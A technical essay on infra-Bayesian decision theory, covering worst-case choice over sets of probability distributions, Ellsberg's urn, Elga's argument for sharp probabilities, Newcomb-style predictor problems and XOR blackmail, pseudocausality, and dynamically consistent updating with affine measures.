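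*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* says that Bob could avoid the loss only by giving up his causal assumption and accepting an odd causal structure. But he can keep believing that his bets don't influence the true answers, whose probabilities are the same under all his policies. Only the choice of question depends on his policy, and in the story, the predictor already foresees his bets before choosing.

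Bob can also have reason to decline the bet without being sure that the predictor is trying to beat him. If he gives that a probability of q, and otherwise expects the predictor to choose a question at random, the expected value of betting is $0.05 × (1 − q) − $0.475 × q. He should decline if q is above about 0.095.

If you have a coin whose tosses the predictor can't foresee, letting it choose your answer is better than declining. You will be right half the time whichever question the predictor asks, and you will gain $0.05 on average. Ingrid would also use the coin if every distribution in her set made the toss independent of the true answers and the predictor's choice, because tossing it would then have a lower expectation of $0.05, compared with zero for declining.

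Such a coin may be hard to find. If the bettor is a deterministic computer program, a predictor with its source code can work out everything it will do. People are also bad at behaving randomly. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. They also describe a seller who can see whether a buyer is tossing a coin and, if so, empties both boxes. A predictor that punished coin-tossing in the two-question bet would make declining the best policy again.

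Ingrid still has two advantages over Bob. She doesn't need a theory of how the predictor chooses its question, or a probability that it is hostile, to be sure that she won't lose on average. Bob needs both, and he may get them wrong.

Ingrid's other advantage is that the worst-case rule gives her a reason to use the coin. Suppose Bob believes that the predictor picks its question at random. He then calculates that the coin and every fixed pair of answers are each worth $0.05, so he may as well give fixed answers, and a predictor that foresees them can beat him. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a causal decision theorist never strictly prefers to randomize. Ingrid strictly prefers the coin because it is the only policy worth $0.05 under every distribution in her set.

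If she has no coin and the predictor actually chooses at random, her caution costs her $0.05 on every question she declines.

### Planning for catastrophe

Readers have objected that someone who always planned for the worst case would have to assume they were about to have a stroke. The same problem arises if a meteor may hit tomorrow. Say that working today is worth 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, while spending the day saying goodbye to your friends is worth 20 if it misses and 1 if it hits. If your credal set includes every probability of a hit, the worst case for both plans is a certain hit. Saying goodbye is then worth 1 and working is worth 0, so you would say goodbye, and you would make the same choice every day.

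Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many sets. It finds the lower expectation of a policy for each set, then averages the results using the prior probabilities of the sets. If set Cᵢ has probability wᵢ, the value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ wᵢ × (min over P in Cᵢ(π) of the expected payoff under P).

Say you give probability 1/2 to the set that allows anything, and 1/2 to a set in which the probability of a hit is at most 1%. Working is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 99 = 49.5, and saying goodbye is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 19.81, or about 10.4. So you go to work, and you would do so even if the more informative set had a probability of only 0.02. A hypothesis on which you were doomed whatever you did would add the same amount to the value of every policy, so it wouldn't affect your choice.

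In Kosoy's view, the agent is therefore pessimistic only about what it can't learn. If the agent can detect that strokes or meteors are rare, a set that reflects this will gain influence. The reply is less reassuring about a disaster that can happen only once, since the agent can't learn its frequency by living through several. How much the agent gives up to guard against such a disaster will then depend heavily on which sets the designers included and what probabilities they gave them.

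An agent that leaves the truth out of its hypotheses doesn't know the real worst case, as another objection points out. But an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include the true distribution without identifying it, as the set for the string whose even-numbered bits are all zero does. If the true distribution for a policy lies in the set, the policy's expected payoff is at least its lower expectation over the set.

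Kosoy gives this guarantee as her reason for planning for the worst member of a set. An agent that planned for the best member would have no similar guarantee. The guarantee may be low, though, and experiments have begun to measure how much ordinary reward an agent loses by pursuing it.

### Averaging over the set

A Bayesian may wonder why the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. For Ellsberg's urn, you could consider every number of blue marbles from 0 to 60 equally likely. The average number is 30, so your probability of drawing blue is 1/3.

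*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) compares agents that average in this way with "Levi agents", named after Isaac Levi, which keep a set of distributions. A Bayesian who assigns probabilities to distributions can still represent some ignorance. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both have a 1/2 probability of landing heads. Finding out which kind the second coin is would settle its toss, while there is nothing more to find out about the fair coin. Shaker and Hüllermeier use this difference to measure a Bayesian's lack of knowledge separately from chance. However, the expected payoff of a single bet depends only on the average probability, so a Bayesian values the same bet equally on either coin.

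Averaging requires some basis for the weights. In Ellsberg's urn, you might instead suppose that somebody tossed a fair coin for each of the sixty marbles to decide whether it would be blue or yellow. The probability of drawing blue is still 1/3, but the probability that all sixty are blue is 1 in 2⁶⁰, where before it was 1 in 61. Both priors look neutral, and nothing you know about the urn favours either.

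Weights that seem to express ignorance can also make you very confident. Suppose you know nothing about the odd-numbered bits of a string, so you give every possible sequence of them the same probability. You are then more than 99.8% sure that between 450 and 550 of the first 1,000 odd-numbered bits are ones. If another agent is choosing those bits, you have no grounds for such confidence.

With a small urn, you can at least list the possibilities. But a predictor may behave in ways too complicated for you to compute. You can't average over forecasts you can't produce, though you can still describe a set that contains them all.

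Averaging the distributions in Ingrid's set doesn't stop Bob from betting either, if the weights are the same for all his policies. Any such average is a single distribution in which each combination of true answers has probability 1/4. Bob started with such a distribution, and he bets whenever he has one. To decline, he needs weights that change with his policy, as they do when he allows for a predictor that responds to his answers.

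### Two bets that look bad separately

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities. Suppose your probability for some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Somebody offers you two bets, one right after the other. You know in advance that both are coming, and you will learn nothing about H in between.

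Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. If you accept both, you finish $5 ahead whether or not H is true, so refusing both must be a mistake.

An agent with an exact probability p never makes this mistake. It accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. But an agent that applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately refuses both. The worst case for A is p = 0.8, where the bet is worth −$5, and the worst case for B is p = 0.1, where it is worth −$7.50. Elga lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that allow an agent to refuse both bets. He adds that his criticism doesn't apply if the rule is meant only for agents who are not perfectly rational.

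The problem disappears if you apply the rule to whole plans.

| Plan | Worst case | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | Any p | $0 |
| Accept A only | p = 0.8 | −$5 |
| Accept B only | p = 0.1 | −$7.50 |
| Accept both | Any p | $5 |

The best plan is to accept both bets. The lower expectations of A and B add up to −$12.50, but together the bets are worth $5, because each pays off exactly when the other loses.

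Elga rejects replies that appeal to plans. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise probability for rain. In one situation, she has refused A and now has to decide about B. In another, nobody ever offered her A. Accepting or refusing B has the same consequences for her in both situations, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in the first and leave her free to refuse it in the second. In his view, having planned to accept B gives her no reason to do so, unless she dislikes breaking plans.

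This is a good objection to a rule that would force Sally to accept B because she had refused A, but under the worst-case rule she would then refuse B, just as if she had never heard of A. If she follows the rule and knows that B is coming, though, she doesn't refuse A. She can foresee that once she has accepted A, she will accept B too, because accepting it gives her a sure $5, while refusing it leaves her with A alone, which is worth −$5. So she accepts both bets without having to bind herself to a plan.

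She has to count her total winnings and know about B in advance. If B comes as a surprise, she refuses A, then refuses B, and misses the $5. If she learned something about H between the bets, she might want to abandon her original plan, so it matters how she updates her set of distributions.

Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Chandler also criticizes Elga's argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

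Elga also objects to rules that are too exact. One such rule would have you bet as if your probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga asks how evidence too vague to justify an exact probability can justify an exact price.

Under the worst-case rule, you would pay up to $10 for the ticket and sell it for no less than $80. At prices in between, you would neither buy nor sell, which is the kind of reluctance that imprecise probabilities are supposed to allow. But Elga could still ask why evidence too vague to support 45% should support limits of exactly 10% and 80%.

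Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Kosoy and Appel defend using sets of distributions for agents that can't compute an exact forecast of a predictor that is simulating them. They could agree with Elga about perfect rationality and still recommend sets to any agent with finite computing power.

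## Writing a perfect predictor into the set

If you know nothing about how the predictor fills the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, your set includes the possibility that the box is empty whatever you do. With an empty box, you get $1,000 for taking both boxes and nothing for taking only the opaque one, so under the worst-case rule you take both. To get a different answer, an infra-Bayesian has to write the predictor's accuracy into the set. In the simplest version of the problem, the predictor never makes a mistake.

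You could write a perfect predictor into the set by letting the set depend directly on your policy and listing, under each policy, only the results of a correct forecast. Kosoy and Appel instead wanted to build the set from environments that respond only to your actions, the kind reinforcement learning theory usually deals with. In each of these environments, the predictor's forecast is fixed before you arrive, and the set contains one environment for every policy the predictor might have foreseen. They then adjust the payoffs so that, in Newcomb's problem, an environment with a wrong forecast is never the worst one for you.

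To draw up this list, you only need to know what the predictor would do if it foresaw each of your policies. The list can be as long as the one a Bayesian needs to compare whole policies.

### An infinite reward for surprising the predictor

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post in Kosoy and Appel's series, introduces an imaginary observation called Nirvana, which gives infinite reward and ends the interaction. You reach Nirvana if you act differently from the policy the predictor foresaw. Newcomb's problem has two policies, so the set contains two environments, one for each policy the predictor could foresee.

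| Your policy | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent compares the entries in the last column and takes one box. The infinite rewards drop out of the comparison, and the agent never expects to receive one.

Kosoy and Appel describe the worst-case rule as a game against an opponent named Murphy, who knows your policy and picks the environment that is worst for you. If Murphy picks a wrong forecast, you go to Nirvana, the outcome Murphy most wants to avoid. So Murphy picks the correct forecast, and you face the same payoffs as with a perfect predictor.

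The trick depends on the agent planning for the worst environment in the set. An agent that planned for the best one would aim for Nirvana, and you would have to make mismatches infinitely bad to make it choose the same way. Kosoy agrees that this reversed version also leads to taking one box. If you combined infinitely bad mismatches with the worst-case rule, every policy would have a value of minus infinity, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

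In Newcomb's problem, any finite reward above $1,000 for surprising the predictor is enough to make taking one box the better policy. But if the forecast is about what you would do in a situation that comes up once in a million plays, you would collect the reward only that often, so it would have to be about a million times larger to have the same effect. An infinite reward has an infinite expected value at any nonzero probability. Kosoy and Appel also considered making Nirvana worth the highest ordinary reward at every later step. They found the mathematics cleaner, but this reward is too weak when the forecast concerns very unlikely situations or the distant future.

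Some of the mathematical objects in Kosoy and Appel's sets assign negative amounts to outcomes. Because Nirvana has infinite value, a negative amount of it would be worth minus infinity, so they had to rule that out. Appel later called the trick a hack that happened to work, and said it now follows directly from a more elegant statement of the theory.

### Deleting the probability of a contradiction

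A 2025 version removes the probability of any course of events in which you act against the forecast, instead of sending you to Nirvana.

Writing a perfect predictor into the set requires contributions. A contribution gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, like a probability distribution, but the numbers may add up to less than 1. For example, a contribution might give heads 0.5 and tails 0.3. The missing 0.2 is the probability of a logical contradiction, such as a perfect predictor being wrong.

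Losses are easier to work with here than payoffs. A loss is a number from 0 for the best possible outcome to 1 for the worst, and the expected loss is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its number in the contribution. The worst case is now the highest expected loss in the set, and you choose the policy that makes it lowest. Deleted probability adds nothing to the sum, so it counts the same as the best outcome. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it would count the same as the worst outcome, so Murphy would look for contradictions instead of avoiding them.

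In Newcomb's problem, let $1,000,000 be a loss of 0 and $1,000 a loss of 1. The other two results in the original table, $0 and $1,001,000, need no assigned loss because they occur only when the predictor is wrong.

| Your policy | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | 0 (all deleted) | 0 |
| Take both | 0 (all deleted) | 1 | 1 |

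Taking one box is again better, without any infinite numbers.

Infra-Bayesians write such problems as supra-POMDPs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard reinforcement learning model in which the world moves between states the agent can't fully see. A supra-POMDP replaces the probabilities of moving from state to state with sets of contributions. For a problem with a predictor, the hidden state records the policy the predictor forecast and everything you have observed so far. At the start of each round, the set allows every possible forecast. If your action agrees with the forecast, you move to the next state with the probabilities given in the problem. If it disagrees, the model deletes all the probability on that path. After each round, the forecast becomes completely uncertain again.

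The theory also adds to each set every contribution that is smaller than one already in it. This makes the mathematics tidier and never changes the highest expected loss, because removing probability can't increase the expected loss.

### A blackmailer who only sends true letters

XOR blackmail is a better test, because you can't always tell when a forecast is wrong. Your house has termites with probability 1%, and if it does, they will cost you $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict perfectly what you would do if you received a letter. In the letter, the blackmailer asks you for $1,000 and states that exactly one of two things is true: either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. (In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) The blackmailer sends the letter only if this statement is true.

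| Policy if you get a letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, you lose $1,000 | No letter, you lose $1,000,000 |
| Refuse | No letter, you lose nothing | Letter comes, you lose $1,000,000 |

Paying has no effect on termites. If you are the kind of person who pays, you get a letter nearly every time you have no termites, and each one costs you $1,000. Take $1,000,000 as a loss of 1 and $1,000 as a loss of 0.001. The expected loss is then

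0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 if you pay, and

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 if you refuse.

In dollars, that is $10,990 against $10,000.

An evidential decision theorist who has just opened a letter pays anyway. Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites and refusing is conclusive evidence that there are, so paying seems to cost $1,000 and refusing $1,000,000. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an earlier version with higher stakes. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. A researcher who has read its source code asks it for $100 million, and if it reasons evidentially, it pays. If the researcher writes on the same terms as the blackmailer, a policy of paying raises the expected loss to about $100.2 million.

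An agent who follows causal decision theory refuses to pay, but for a questionable reason. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) compares such an agent, Carl, with Fiona, who chooses as if she were setting the output of the reasoning that the predictor also goes through. Suppose each has termites, has received a letter and has refused to pay. Carl thinks that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. But then the letter would have been false, and the blackmailer never sends a false letter. Fiona thinks that if she had paid, the blackmailer would have foreseen it and sent no letter.

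The set for XOR blackmail has one environment in which the blackmailer predicted that you would pay and one in which the prediction was that you would refuse. Suppose first that your policy is to pay. If the blackmailer predicted this, your expected loss is 0.01099, as before. If the blackmailer predicted a refusal, a letter comes only when you have termites, which has a 1% chance. You then pay, which contradicts the prediction, so the model deletes that 1%. (This is the case Carl imagines.) In the remaining 99%, no letter comes and you lose nothing, so the expected loss is 0.

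Now suppose your policy is to refuse. If the blackmailer predicted that you would pay, a letter comes whenever there are no termites, which is 99% of the time. Your refusal would contradict the prediction, so the model deletes that 99%. In the other 1%, you have termites and no letter, and you lose $1,000,000. Counting $1,000,000 as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.01. It is the same if the blackmailer predicted that you would refuse.

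| Your policy | Blackmailer foresaw paying | Blackmailer foresaw refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01099 | 0 (1% deleted) | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 (99% deleted) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The worst-case losses equal the losses from the direct calculation, and the agent refuses to pay.

### Getting out what you put in

One critic of infra-Bayesianism finds this circular. Someone who already knows that a perfect predictor can't be wrong adds the wrong forecasts to the table, gives them an infinite value, and then ignores them because of that value. The critic asks why not cross them out by hand instead. In the critic's view, the theory returns the answer its users built into it, and the calculation makes that answer look like a discovery.

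Ordinary probability can also rule out the cases where the predictor is wrong. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models Newcomb's problem with an agent that picks an action and a predictor that guesses it, each starting from an uninformative prior. It then conditions on the guess being correct. If you treat the prior as two fair coin tosses, each of the four combinations of action and guess starts with probability 1/4. Conditioning lowers the two combinations with wrong guesses to zero and raises the two with correct guesses to 1/2, so an agent that takes one box is certain to find $1,000,000.

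In XOR blackmail, crossing out needs more care. Suppose a Bayesian gives each forecast a probability of 1/2, removes only the courses of events in which an action contradicts the forecast, and rescales the rest. The expected loss is then 0.01099/1.99, or about 0.0055, for paying and 0.02/1.01, or about 0.0198, for refusing, so this Bayesian pays the blackmailer. The worst-case rule avoids the mistake because it never averages the correct forecast with a wrong one that makes the policy look better. But the Bayesian can also avoid it by conditioning on the forecast being right about the whole policy, including how they would have responded to a letter that never came. The expected losses are then again 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the Bayesian refuses.

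Another reader objected that in Newcomb's problem the infra-Bayesian agent only does what an evidential decision theorist would do if certain that the predictor is never wrong. A supporter of the theory replied that an agent can't store a probability for every possible world, and that the two agents act differently in counterfactual mugging, where the infra-Bayesian agent pays and the evidential agent refuses. But an updateless Bayesian also pays, so this case distinguishes the theory only from evidential decision theory.

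Kosoy and Appel proved a theorem that makes the likeness to updateless decision theory exact. It applies to any set of policy-dependent environments in which what you would do in the far future makes little difference to what happens now. You can translate such a set into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis under which the optimal policies are exactly those with the highest worst-case payoff over the set. If the set contains a single environment, these are the policies an updateless agent would choose. So for a problem that somebody has already written down, the critic is right that the theory gives back what the modeller put in. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls its own analysis of a list of well-known puzzles "cheating, in a sense" because it assumes the agent starts with the correct hypothesis.

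Kosoy first answers the critic that, with contributions, you no longer need to invent a reward, because the model just stops wherever a contradiction occurs. Her main argument is that single puzzles are the wrong test. Evidential and causal decision theory both assume an agent that already knows how the world works, in the form its decision rule requires, and neither explains how the agent learned it. She would rather ask what happens when a learning agent repeatedly plays a game with a predictor. According to Kosoy, a classical reinforcement learner can fail to find the best policy in such games, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably approaches the best possible reward in every such game that satisfies a condition she calls pseudocausality.

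This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it changes the purpose of the encoding, which would now be to give a learner a hypothesis that it can mix with others and test against experience. Kosoy grants that her infra-Bayesian learner is a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm itself. When she replied to the critic, nobody had found an efficient algorithm for supra-POMDPs. The critic was not persuaded and thought their philosophical disagreement was too deep for mathematics to settle the matter.

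### When you can see into the box

The critic's best evidence is transparent Newcomb, a puzzle in which the encoding gives a bad answer. Both boxes are transparent, so you see whether the $1,000,000 is there before you choose. The predictor puts it in its box if and only if it foresees that you would take only that box on seeing it full.

A policy now has to specify what you would do if you saw a full box and if you saw an empty one. If you would take only that box when you saw it full, the predictor fills it and you get $1,000,000. If you would take both boxes when you saw it full, the predictor leaves it empty and you get at most $1,000. Let $1,000,000 be a loss of 0, $1,000 a loss of 0.999, and nothing a loss of 1.

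| If full, you take | If empty, you take | Actual loss | Worst forecast for you | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 0 | Both if full, one if empty | 1 |
| One | Both | 0 | Both if full, both if empty | 0.999 |
| Both | One | 1 | Both if full, one if empty | 1 |
| Both | Both | 0.999 | Both if full, both if empty | 0.999 |

Under the policy in the second row, Murphy can pick the environment in which the predictor predicted that you would always take both boxes and so left the large box empty. You see the empty box and take both, as predicted. The prediction is wrong about what you would have done with a full box, but you never see a full box, so you never contradict it. The model therefore deletes nothing, and you get $1,000.

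Under the worst-case rule, you should take both boxes if the large one is empty. What you would do if it were full makes no difference, because you expect it to be empty whatever policy you consider. An agent that happens to choose a policy of taking only the large box when it is full will get $1,000,000, but it has no reason to prefer that policy to one that earns $1,000.

Nirvana has the same weakness. Its infinite reward has no effect if the probability of reaching it is exactly zero.

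The problem disappears if the rule changes slightly, so that the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it foresees that you would take both boxes on seeing it empty. Your best policy is then to take only the large box if it is empty and both if it is full. The predictor has to fill it, and you leave with $1,001,000. Murphy can't use a false forecast to leave the box empty, because you would see the empty box, take it alone, and contradict the forecast.

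Kosoy and Appel distinguish two kinds of bargain. In the first, you make a bad situation worse so that it never arises, as when you take only an empty box. Their encoding handles these bargains. In the second, you make a good situation slightly worse so that it can arise, as when you leave $1,000 behind when the large box is full. With a perfect predictor, the encoding can fail on these, because a false forecast keeps you out of the situation in which you could prove it false.

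Their posts also contain two repairs. You can drop environments that respond only to your actions and let the set depend directly on your policy, which is how the theorem about updateless agents covers transparent Newcomb. Or you can keep those environments and give Nirvana an infinitely small but positive probability wherever a false forecast would otherwise go unnoticed. Because the reward is infinite, even that probability is enough to deter Murphy.

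### Which problems the encoding gets right

Roughly, a problem is pseudocausal if what you would do after observations that never occur makes no difference to how well you do. To define this exactly, we say a policy is optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when the predictor foresees it correctly. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal if it acts as π* would in every situation that π has a positive probability of meeting.

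In transparent Newcomb, let π* be the policy of taking one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty, and let π be the policy of always taking both. A player who follows π always finds the large box empty and takes both, as π* would. Yet π earns $1,000 and π* earns $1,000,000, so π* doesn't have the required property. The only other optimal policy is always taking one box. It fails in the same way when compared with the policy of taking both if the large box is full and one if it is empty. Transparent Newcomb is therefore not pseudocausal.

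XOR blackmail is pseudocausal because refusing is optimal and a player who would pay receives the letter 99% of the time, then pays where a refuser would not. Newcomb's original problem, counterfactual mugging and the version of transparent Newcomb in which the predictor considers what the player would do on seeing an empty box are also pseudocausal.

The theorem that goes with this definition concerns problems that repeat forever, with finitely many steps in each round. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the loss in round k, counting from zero, has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. The closer γ is to 1, the more the agent cares about distant rounds. Let R(π) be the expected discounted loss of a policy π when every forecast is correct, and W(π) its worst-case loss under the supra-POMDP. If the problem is pseudocausal, then

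min W(π) − min R(π) → 0 as γ → 1,

where each minimum is over all policies for the repeated problem. Moreover, if you choose a policy for each γ so that its worst-case loss W comes arbitrarily close to the minimum as γ → 1, its actual loss R also comes arbitrarily close to its own minimum.

So an agent that is patient enough and does well by the worst-case rule will also do well against the real predictor. Pseudocausality is sufficient for this result, but the theorem doesn't cover problems that lack it. It also takes the supra-POMDP as given, so it doesn't address whether an agent that starts with many hypotheses would come to rely on this one.

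### What a small chance of error changes

Transparent Newcomb becomes pseudocausal if the predictor sometimes errs. Suppose it still fills the large box 1% of the time when it foresees that you would take both boxes on seeing the large one full. Your policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Murphy again picks the false forecast that you would always take both. In 99% of rounds, you find the large box empty and take both, which is consistent with the forecast. In the other 1%, you find it full and take it alone, which contradicts the forecast, so the model deletes that possibility.

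With Nirvana, the 1% chance would deter Murphy in the first round, since 1% of an infinite reward is infinite. With contributions, deterring Murphy takes repeated rounds. If Murphy keeps up the false forecast for n rounds, the remaining weight is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 after 100 rounds and 0.007 after 500.

Murphy can do better by using the false forecast in only some rounds. Over 500 rounds, the worst case for you is about 100 uses. The forecast then keeps a weight of about 0.37, and you get an empty box a fifth of the time, for an average loss of about 0.073. The table compares this policy with always taking both boxes, on a scale where $1,001,000 is a loss of 0 and nothing is a loss of 1.

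| Rounds | Weight of a false forecast in every round | Worst-case average loss: one if full, both if empty | Worst-case average loss: always both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.073 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 0.004 | 0.989 |

The two policies tie in a single round, but over more rounds it is better to take only one box when the large one is full. That policy's worst-case loss approaches 0.001, which on this scale is the loss from getting $1,000,000 every time. If you always take both boxes, Murphy can use the correct forecast, which you never contradict, so repetition doesn't help you.

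The general theorem has a similar proof. Suppose you follow the optimal policy π* in every round. In a pseudocausal problem, any forecast that would give you more than the optimal loss has some chance of being contradicted by what you do. Only finitely many forecasts need checking, so some fraction below 1, say 0.99, limits how much weight can survive each round with such a forecast. If Murphy uses these forecasts in many rounds, almost no weight is left, and a few such rounds hardly matter to a patient agent. With γ = 0.999999, for instance, the first 500 rounds together have a discount weight of only about 0.0005.

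### Whether an agent should succeed at transparent Newcomb

Kosoy leans towards accepting that an agent may fail when the predictor is perfect, though she calls this debatable. An agent that succeeds in every such problem must stick to its policy even after an observation that its hypothesis rules out completely. A learner can't do this, because it has to discard any hypothesis that gave probability zero to what it sees and act on the others. Kosoy thinks an agent can stick to earlier plans too rigidly, and she would give up some of that commitment to keep the ability to learn.

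Kosoy also appeals to fairness. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a problem that rewards agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Nobody thinks other agents are irrational because they do badly there, so any theory needs a rule about which problems count against it. Kosoy proposes that only pseudocausal ones should. The critic thinks a good learner should find a way to solve the others too. Kosoy replied that an impossibility theorem probably rules this out, though she didn't have one.

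Repeated transparent Newcomb looks like a poor candidate for such a theorem. A learner that experimented with whole policies, as in the repeated Newcomb's problem, would soon find that the box is full whenever its policy is to take one box on seeing it full. Kosoy has said that blind trial and error among policies is easy to design but misses the point, because it ignores regularities in the world and would be hopeless with a billion policies. That is a good reason not to rely on it in general, but it would work here, so being learnable and being pseudocausal are different properties.

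Kosoy no longer considers pseudocausality quite the right condition in infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which agents also have beliefs about which computations the world is running. A physicalist agent would take one box in the straightforward repeated version of transparent Newcomb, but it would still differ from an updateless agent in stranger cases. In one of Kosoy's examples, you press button A or button B and then play Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the opaque box only if you would take one box after pressing either button. An updateless agent takes one box, but the physicalist agent may take both because it doesn't regard someone who pressed the other button as really itself, and so has no firm view of what that person would do.

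Another defence of accepting the failure is that no real predictor is perfect, and any error of the right kind makes transparent Newcomb pseudocausal. But the smaller the error, the longer the agent waits for the benefit. If the predictor mistakenly fills the box once in a million rounds instead of once in a hundred, the weight of a false forecast takes about a million rounds to fall to 0.37. Over a thousand rounds against such a predictor, the two policies would score almost the same under the worst-case rule, even though one of them earns a thousand times as much per round.

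## Updating the set without reversing earlier plans

So far, the infra-Bayesian agent has compared complete policies at the start. An agent that acts over time also has to choose partway through, after it has learned something, so it needs a rule for updating its set of distributions. A rule is dynamically consistent if the plan that looked best beforehand still looks best after the agent makes an observation the plan covered. The obvious rule, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, isn't dynamically consistent.

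### How a good plan falls apart

This example uses Ellsberg's urn again, with black in place of blue, so 30 of the 90 balls are red and the other 60 are black or yellow. Somebody draws a ball and tells you only whether it is yellow. If it is, you win $100. Otherwise, you bet on red or black and win $100 if you are right.

You choose a plan before the draw. A plan to bet on black wins unless the ball is red, and a plan to bet on red wins unless it is black. The worst-case probability of winning is again 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, so under the worst-case rule you plan to bet on black.

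You then learn that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn holds n black balls, Bayes' rule gives red a probability of 30/(30 + n), which is 1/3 if n is 60 and 1 if n is 0. The worst-case probability is therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so you switch to red, even though you knew beforehand that you might hear this news.

Once you learn the ball isn't yellow, you turn against black because the urn might have no black balls. Before the draw, that possibility didn't count against your plan, because such an urn would hold 60 yellow balls, all of which would win. It would also give "not yellow" a probability of only 1/3, whereas an urn with no yellow balls would make it certain. Conditioning each distribution separately discards both facts.

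If you foresee this switch, you will pay to avoid the news. Betting on black without the news is worth $66.67 in the worst case, but if you learn whether the ball is yellow, you will switch to red, which is worth $33.33. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives this as one reason to want dynamic consistency, because without it free information can make you worse off by your own standards.

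Some readers of Kosoy and Appel's work have asked why an agent that now knows the ball isn't yellow should follow its earlier self's wishes, which took into account what yellow would have paid. Kosoy answers that the same objection applies to Bayes' rule, since nothing forces today's beliefs to follow from yesterday's prior. She wants to know how an agent should act if its earlier self could enforce its wishes, and regret guarantees measure a learner's performance from that earlier point of view. She allows that an agent may have good reason to trust its later judgement if it has since run computations its earlier self hadn't run.

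Another reader thought the requirement too strict for an agent that is still changing its basic concepts. The usual argument for consistency is that others can exploit an inconsistent agent, but they can do so only if the agent returns to roughly its starting situation. Kosoy saw no need to weaken the requirement, since the theory already meets it.

### Weights and offsets

The infra-Bayesian update keeps both of the facts that conditioning loses. Each member of the set becomes a pair (m, b), which Aryal and colleagues call an affine measure. The first part, m, gives each outcome a weight, like a probability, but the weights need not add up to 1. The second part, b, is an offset, which records payoff from outcomes that observation has already excluded. If a choice pays f(o) in outcome o, the pair values it at

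b + Σ m(o) × f(o),

and the agent goes by the lowest value any pair in the set gives. An ordinary distribution P starts out as the pair (P, 0).

Now you observe something. Let L(o) be 1 if outcome o is consistent with the observation and 0 if it isn't, and let g(o) be what o pays under your policy. The update replaces (m, b) with (m′, b′), where

m′(o) = m(o) × L(o),

b′ = b + Σ m(o) × (1 − L(o)) × g(o).

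Updating deletes the weight on outcomes that the observation rules out and adds the payoff you expected from them to the offset. The same formulas work for noisy observations if L(o) is the probability of making the observation when the outcome is o.

In the urn example, $100 counts as 1. Checking the two most extreme urns is enough, because the update is linear and never turns a mixture into a new extreme member.

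| Urn | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset from yellow | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 yellow, no black | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 black, no yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Black is still worth 2/3 and red 1/3, so you bet on black as planned.

To see why this always works, substitute the new weights and offset into the formula for a pair's value:

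b′ + Σ m′(o) × f(o) = b + Σ m(o) × [L(o) × f(o) + (1 − L(o)) × g(o)].

The right-hand side is the value, before the observation, of a complete plan that yields f in the outcomes still possible after it and g in the others. Each pair therefore assigns every remaining choice the same value it assigned earlier to the plan containing that choice, so the lowest value across the pairs is also the same.

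The full update also rescales the results by subtracting one number from all the offsets and dividing all the pairs by a second number, so that a payoff of 0 in every remaining outcome is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 in every remaining outcome is worth 1. This doesn't change which choice is best. If the set contains a single distribution, the subtraction removes the offset and the division turns the weights into conditional probabilities, so the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

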